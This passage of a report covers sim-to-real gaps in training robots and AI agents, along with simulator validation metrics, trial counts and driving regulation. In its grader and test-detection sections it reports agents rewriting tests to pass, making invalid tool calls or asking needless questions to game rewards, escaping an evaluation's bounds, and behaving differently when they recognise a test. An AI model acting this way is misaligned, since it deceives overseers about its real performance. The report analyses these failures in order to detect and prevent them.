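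After training, the score on this test rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. Scores on two public tests rose by less, from 65.1% to 73.7% and from 47.3% to 61.7%. This pattern would be expected if practice on realistic tasks helps most with similar tasks. However, the model also trained on a large amount of extra code, and Cursor did not train a version in a less faithful environment for comparison. The results therefore don't show how much the environment's fidelity contributed.

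A perfect copy of the software still leaves out the person using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues identify the user as the hardest part of Cursor's environment to simulate, so they train partly on real use. They release a version of the agent, convert users' reactions into rewards, update the model and release it again, as often as every five hours. The gains were small. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

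### Graders as the weakest part

Robots that exploit a simulator usually take advantage of faulty physics, while software agents more often exploit the grader. Preventing this was the most consistent quality concern among the people Barber and Denain interviewed. One interviewee described agents that found the solution to a programming task in later versions of the code, which the developers had left on the virtual computer.

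Training can turn a rare trick into an agent's main approach. Suppose an agent honestly fixes 30% of bugs, but in 1 attempt in 1,000 it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. Assume that each round of training scales how often the agent uses each approach in proportion to its average score. Cheating scores 1 and honest work averages 0.3, so the odds of cheating rise by a factor of about 3.3 in each round.

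| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Grader's pass rate | Bugs really fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 38% | 27% |
| 6 | 58% | 71% | 13% |
| 8 | 94% | 96% | 2% |

Real training is less regular, and the agent would also get better at honest work. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in small language models, which began to cheat around the time their real success rate stopped improving or started to fall. A developer who sees only the grader's score could mistake the cheating for progress.

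Jackson and colleagues report two examples from live training. They originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so when the agent was likely to fail a task, it learned to make an invalid call on purpose to avoid the penalty. They fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. Later, the agent began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

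They argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use because real users complain when their work isn't done. That seems right for failures users can see, such as missing edits, but less so for a hidden security flaw or a duplicate refund, which few customers would report.

Graders can also reject good work. In the customer service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, an automatic grader compared the final database with the expected one. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The customers may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. But the grader gives the same mark to a task the agent failed and to one it completed in an unexpected way, so an agent that trains on these marks may learn to avoid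 good solutions.

### How far the habit spreads

An agent that learns to cheat in one environment may also cheat elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code*, models that learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on other programming tasks. They cheated less often on harder tasks, probably because cheating was also harder there. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating found new ways to cheat in new environments. In some cases they also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading.

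The risk extends beyond small experiments. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR described agents that had left the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored. A flawed grader can therefore do more damage than an error that affects only one task. Replacing a simulated website removes a trick that works only there, but an agent that learns to look for whatever determines its score can apply that habit in any environment with a grader.

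### Telling a test from real use

An agent that can distinguish training from deployment could also behave differently in each. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the company's model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn a better reward. He gives no figures, but the problem follows from how training works.

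A policy can respond to any clue that it is in training, such as an unrealistic customer name, an empty inbox or a bug in a copied website. For example, one refund agent might always check before retrying, while another checks only when it notices such a clue. If every training episode contains a clue, the two agents behave identically and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour the first. The difference appears only after deployment.

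Tests can also understate how often an agent breaks rules if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, a fifth of the true rate.

Copying the production system accurately removes many of these clues, in addition to teaching the agent the right skills. Developers can also train a separate model to distinguish records of training from records of real use. If the model succeeds, the agent might be able to tell them apart too, and developers can fix the differences the model relies on. Failure is less conclusive, because the agent might notice something the model missed.

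### Programming and office work

Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than professions like law or sales. Programming languages have exact rules, so code that works in a training environment will usually work elsewhere. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. But most office work involves other people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

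Research on simulated users supports part of this argument. Suh and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of real requests, a more realistic simulated user made no significant difference to the assistant's results in mathematics and programming. It made the largest difference in creative writing, where success depends more on what the user wants.

But the boundary can also run within a profession. Programmers also have to interpret vague requests and choose designs that colleagues can maintain, and tests of the code don't measure either skill well, while plenty of office work takes place in software that developers can copy. Barber and Denain report rapid growth in environments for tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The refund agent's job includes both kinds of work, since a ledger can show whether each customer was paid exactly once but not whether an angry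 customer felt fairly treated.

"Almost impossible" also seems too strong. Imperfect simulated users can still be useful, since people preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator, though only by a modest margin. Developers can also avoid simulating people by training on real use, as Cursor does.

Training on real use is harder in many other professions than in programming. Cursor's users typically respond to an edit within an hour, and they can undo a bad one. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract holds up in court, and an agent that experiments with real refunds spends money. Lee is probably right that these professions are harder to train for, but his forecast also depends on how quickly simulated users and live training improve. Nobody has measured the sim-to-real gap across a range of office jobs.

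## Checking whether a simulator is good enough to rely on

Measuring a sim-to-real gap takes real trials, and developers use simulators largely to avoid those. In practice they compare a simulator with a limited number of real results, then rely on it for policies and conditions that they haven't tried on the real system. What such a comparison justifies depends on the question it answers:

| Question | How to check | What a good result justifies |
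| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the simulator reproduce recorded behaviour? | Replay recorded commands and compare the motion | Simulating the kinds of motion in the recording |
| Does it rank policies as reality does? | Run several policies in both and compare the order | Choosing between similar policies |
| Does it predict how often a policy succeeds or fails? | Compare the success rates | Deciding whether a policy is safe enough to deploy |

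In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) propose measures that include the probability that a policy's real-world success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given its success rate in simulation.

A simulator can do well on one question and badly on another. Singh's learned model of ANYmal predicted held-out parts of its recording accurately but produced policies that fell over. Ranking and success rates can come apart too. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers test four policies (the figures are invented):

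| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on real pavements | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| B | 92% | 50% | 42 points |
| C | 88% | 30% | 58 points |
| D | 84% | 10% | 74 points |

The simulator ranks all four policies correctly. The *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, is exactly 1, because the real success rate is always five times the simulated rate minus 410 points. But policy A fails on 30% of real deliveries, compared with 4% in simulation. An engineer who relied on the simulated rate would overestimate the policy's real performance, just as the underwater vehicle's simulator wrongly predicted success.

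The engineers could use the straight line to correct the simulated rates, but this would multiply any error in those rates by five, including errors due to chance.

Two other common measures concern the ranking. *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) penalizes a wrong ordering more when the policies' real success rates R are far apart:

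MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of policies, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the example, Spearman correlation is 1 and MMRV is 0, which are perfect scores, even though simulated and real success differ by 50 points on average. That average gap is therefore worth reporting too.

### Robots that slid along walls

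An early check of this kind exposed a serious fault in Habitat, a popular simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the results of a navigation contest held entirely in Habitat would carry over to a real robot. Agents in the contest had to find their way to a given point in an unfamiliar building.

Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then trained nine policies in simulation, using different kinds of camera input and training settings. In each layout, each policy attempted five routes, three times each in simulation and three times each on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

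They recorded whether each run succeeded and a score called SPL, which also rewards short routes. A successful run scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failed run scores zero.

With the contest's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18.

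Part of the cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and games work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players. The policies learned to take shortcuts by steering into obstacles. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line, even if the line passed through a wall, so the measured length of a route could be less than that of the shortest possible route. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

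Kadian and colleagues then looked for better test settings. They turned sliding on and off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, without retraining the policies. The best combination had no sliding and no random error.

| | Contest settings | Best settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

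The simulated scores also moved closer to the real ones. Averaged over the nine policies, simulated SPL was 0.10 too high with the contest settings and 0.05 too low with the new ones. The error for an individual policy could still be large. One policy scored 0.58 on the real robot, 0.80 in simulation with the contest settings, and 0.44 with the new ones.

The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to measure the correlation. With only nine policies, the estimates are also imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the success correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 with the old settings and from about 0.41 to 0.97 with the new ones. A test with new policies would have been more convincing. The explanation is still persuasive, because the robot physically can't slide through an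 obstacle.

Turning off sliding made Habitat a better test of policies, but the study doesn't show that training without sliding works better. The three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random error, so this isn't a fair comparison.

A later study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found an even larger change in correlation. A general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results on four tasks, while simulations built to resemble the real experiments had a correlation of 0.895.

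### Simulators as stand-ins for real tests

Developers now use simulators to compare large robot models that learned mostly from real data. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, from June 2026, compares three simulators on the same job. The researchers tested five vision-language-action models on up to nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up a banana. They varied the tasks by changing the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to handle. In total, they ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

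| Simulator | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the models | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

(These are averages over the disturbances. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, so its average covers three of the four.)

The simulators also differed in which disturbances hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the worst, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes in layout were by far the worst. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might spend months training the robot to handle layout changes while it kept failing on unfamiliar objects.

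The last row of the table shows the effect of fine-tuning the models on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM before testing them there. This helps separate a model's real weaknesses from its unfamiliarity with simulated images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, perhaps because the models had begun to memorize the tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the simulated score may not exactly reflect the version a developer plans to deploy.

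The ranking from real trials is also uncertain. With five real trials per task, each model had about 45 trials under each disturbance, so chance alone could move its success rate by about seven percentage points. Some apparent simulator errors may therefore be errors in the real ranking.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks that ranked four models in the same order as RoboArena, a system for comparing models on real robots. A random ordering would have had a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The Pearson correlation between RoboLab success rates and RoboArena ratings was only 0.68, but the ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship. The comparison can't show whether RoboLab's success rates, which ranged from 3.4% to 28.0% for these models, are realistic.

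A very high correlation between simulated and real success can come from an easy test. In *ArtVIP*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2025) built detailed simulated models of 992 objects with moving parts, such as drawers and ovens. They first checked the motion by using known weights to pull a real drawer, tracking it with cameras, and comparing its movement with the simulated drawer's. They then used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to close a bin, and reported a correlation of 0.9886 between simulated and real success.

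That figure comes from five checkpoints, or saved versions, of a policy from one training run, each tested in 100 simulated trials and 30 real ones. Success rose steeply during training, so almost any reasonable simulator would rank a late checkpoint above an early one. Choosing between two well-trained policies is much harder. The correlation also doesn't measure how far simulated success rates are from real ones. If every checkpoint had succeeded half as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation would have been exactly 1. The results table has only one success rate per checkpoint, so readers can't compare the simulated and real rates.

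Learned simulators have produced similar results:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside a video model and produced a ranking close to their real one. The agreement improved as the number of trials increased.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 matched sessions. But its video model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to react to a mistaken prediction.
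- *DREAM* (2026) tested three kinds of policy in reconstructions of real scenes. The ranking was correct on both tasks, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case.

The error in *DREAM* was on the cautious side. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes another video model that tracked relative performance fairly well but underestimated success. The survey also notes that some validations rest on little real testing. One simulator's ranking of six models agreed exactly with the ranking from 8,749 human comparisons, but its comparison with real robots covered only one task and three policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found weaker rank agreement across five checkpoints, equivalent to about eight of the ten pairs being in the right order.

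Most of these comparisons used policies that had never trained in the simulator under test, so the policies could not have learned to exploit its errors, as Habitat's policies did when they learned to slide. Developers who use reinforcement learning should therefore validate their simulator with policies trained in it, preferably using a new set of policies after each round of training.

### How many trials a claim needs

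A correlation can support a choice between policies, but a claim about safety needs a failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n is about 3/p when p is small

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 1%. A rate below 1 in a million needs about 3 million. For the warehouse robot, at 40 seconds per box, 300 trials take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but 3 million take 3.8 years. Any failure raises the requirement:

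| Failures observed | Trials needed for a rate below 1% | Trials needed for a rate below 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million |

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 trips on only ten routes, 30 on each. If failures depend mainly on the route, perhaps because of an unusual kerb, the engineers have tested little more than ten cases. Ten successes in a row are only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. If the engineers change the policy halfway through, they can't simply combine the trials from before and after the change.

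It is practical to run 3 million simulated trials, but they measure only how often the robot fails in the simulator. Suppose side winds tip over the real robot on 1 trip in 1,000, and the simulator has no wind. Three million simulated trips without a fall would appear to show a fall rate below 1 in a million, when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Even 300 real trips would have a 74% chance of showing no falls.

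If neither the simulated nor the real trips contain a failure, the real trips alone still support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a lower rate, the engineers need evidence that the simulator represents rare failures correctly. They can validate parts of a rare event separately, for example by measuring how often strong gusts occur and how much force it takes to tip the robot, but this works only for causes they have thought of.

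Simulation can help more directly with estimating an ordinary success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, with the same objects and starting positions. They use these pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

estimated real success = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

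Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in simulation (88%) and 35 times on the robot (70%). Subtracting this 18-point gap from 90% gives an estimated success rate of 72% on the robot.

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, but a bad simulator makes it less precise. Suppose the policy succeeds equally often in simulation and in reality. With plenty of simulated trials, this formula is then more precise than using the real trials alone only if the correlation between paired outcomes is above 0.5. If the robot and the simulator fail on unrelated objects, the correlation is zero and the simulated trials make the estimate less precise. This correlation is measured across trials of one policy, so it can be low even if the simulator ranks different policies almost perfectly.

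Badithela and colleagues found that their method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise result. In one of their examples, the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number at all. The reduction is useful but modest, and it applies to estimates of average success, so it does not make a failure rate of 1 in a million practical to verify.

### Rules for simulator credibility

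Regulators of automated driving face the same problem, since manufacturers can't stage every dangerous situation on a real road. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185.

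According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria". They must also demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Under the proposal, these tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation software.

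The European Union's own rules, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, spell out what a manufacturer has to demonstrate:

- what the simulation tool covers
- that it is valid for the scenario concerned
- how its results compare with physical tests.

A simulator therefore has to be validated separately for each scenario. A manufacturer that has validated its simulator for changing lanes on a dry motorway can't use that evidence to support simulations of a child running out on a wet street. The rules also forbid approval based on simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness physical tests, such as at least five minutes of lane keeping where that scenario applies. Five minutes of driving can't establish a low crash rate, so these tests are spot checks on the vehicle, and the case that it is safe in rare events still depends heavily on simulation.

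The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. It added requirements for automated valet parking and made it possible to approve such vehicles in unlimited numbers, but left the requirements for simulation tools unchanged.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers any engineering model that supports an important decision. Assessors grade several aspects of a model's credibility, such as the quality of its input data, its agreement with real measurements and the treatment of uncertainty, rather than declaring it valid or invalid. The person making the decision can therefore see a low grade in any one area. For a delivery robot's simulator, engineers might give a high grade to braking, which they have measured, and a low one to the behaviour of children, which they have mostly guessed, a difference that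 a single correlation would hide.

### Checks after deployment

A validated simulator can become inaccurate as the machine wears or its surroundings change. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road and to fit a system that stores safety-relevant data. The EU rules also require a process for fixing safety problems found after vehicles enter service. Developers of other robots can use similar records to keep checking their simulators.

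Stopping distance is a convenient measure for the delivery robot. After each real stop, the simulator calculates how far the robot should have travelled, given its logged speed, load and brake command. Let e be the real distance minus the predicted one. The engineers can then keep a running total that ignores small errors:

new S = max(0, S + e − k)

The engineers investigate when S passes a threshold. Suppose e normally varies by about 5 centimetres either side of zero. With k set at 2.5 centimetres and the threshold at 25, random variation causes a false alarm about once in 930 stops. If worn brakes lengthen every stop by 5 centimetres, the alarm goes off after about ten stops on average. By comparison, the engineers would need to watch around 800 deliveries to reliably notice a rise in failures from 1% to 2%. Drift in a measured quantity can therefore be noticeable long before a change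 in the success rate.

When the alarm goes off, the engineers can replay the logged commands in the simulator. If the simulated robot moves differently from the real one, they need to refit the simulator's dynamics. If the movements match but the log contains loads or slopes outside the training ranges, they need to widen those ranges. They should also check for faults in the sensors that produced the log.

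An incident, such as a collision with a bollard at dusk, can become a new training case:

1. Reconstruct the event in the simulator from the log.
2. Run the deployed policy in the reconstruction. If it avoids the bollard, the simulator is missing whatever caused the collision, and the engineers should find that first.
3. Vary the light, the speed and the position of the bollard. Use most of the variations for training and keep the rest for testing.
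4. Retrain the policy, then repeat the old tests as well as the new ones, because learning to avoid bollards may have made the robot worse at something else.
5. Return to the hardware tests that the change could affect before updating the whole fleet.

Near misses are worth treating the same way, since they are more common than collisions. Logs from real use are especially valuable when the agent is a language model that can recognize a test.

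Logs cover only what the current policy does, so the engineers would need to run new braking tests at higher speeds before deploying a retrained policy that drives faster.
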